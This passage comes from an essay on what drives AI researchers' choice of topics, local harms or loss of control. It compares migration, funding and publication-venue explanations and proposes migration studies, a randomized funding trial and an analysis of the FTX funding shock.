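| If the main cause is | A Hausa speaker moves from Kano to London | A donor starts paying for work on Nigeria | A leading conference opens a track for it |
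|---|---|---|---|
| Living there | She does less of it | Little change outside Nigeria | Little change outside Nigeria |
| Speaking the language | She keeps doing it | More, but only from speakers | More, but only from speakers |
| Money | Depends on her new funder | More, from anyone | Little change |
| A place to publish | She keeps doing it | Little change | More, from anyone |

Publication databases already track moves between institutions, so a study could compare researchers' topics before and after they migrate. Migrants differ from researchers who stay, but each migrant's earlier papers provide a baseline. If living in a place leads researchers to study its harms, those who return home should take up local harms again.

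The effect of funding is easier to test, since donors could choose at random among proposals that reviewers rate about equally. Suppose 20% of unfunded groups and 40% of funded groups would spend the next three years mainly on local harms. A trial with about 80 funded and 80 unfunded groups would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. India's five grants are far too few, but several donors could pool their results.

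Past funding shocks offer a quicker but rougher answer. The collapse of FTX in 2022 cut off money for safety outreach in Latin America for reasons unrelated to what anyone there was studying. Researchers could compare the topics of groups that lost funding with those of similar groups that kept it. If the groups that lost money turned from loss of control to local harms, that would suggest that foreign donors had been choosing their topics. If they simply stopped publishing, that would suggest that the money had paid for researchers, and it would still be unknown what they would have chosen to study.
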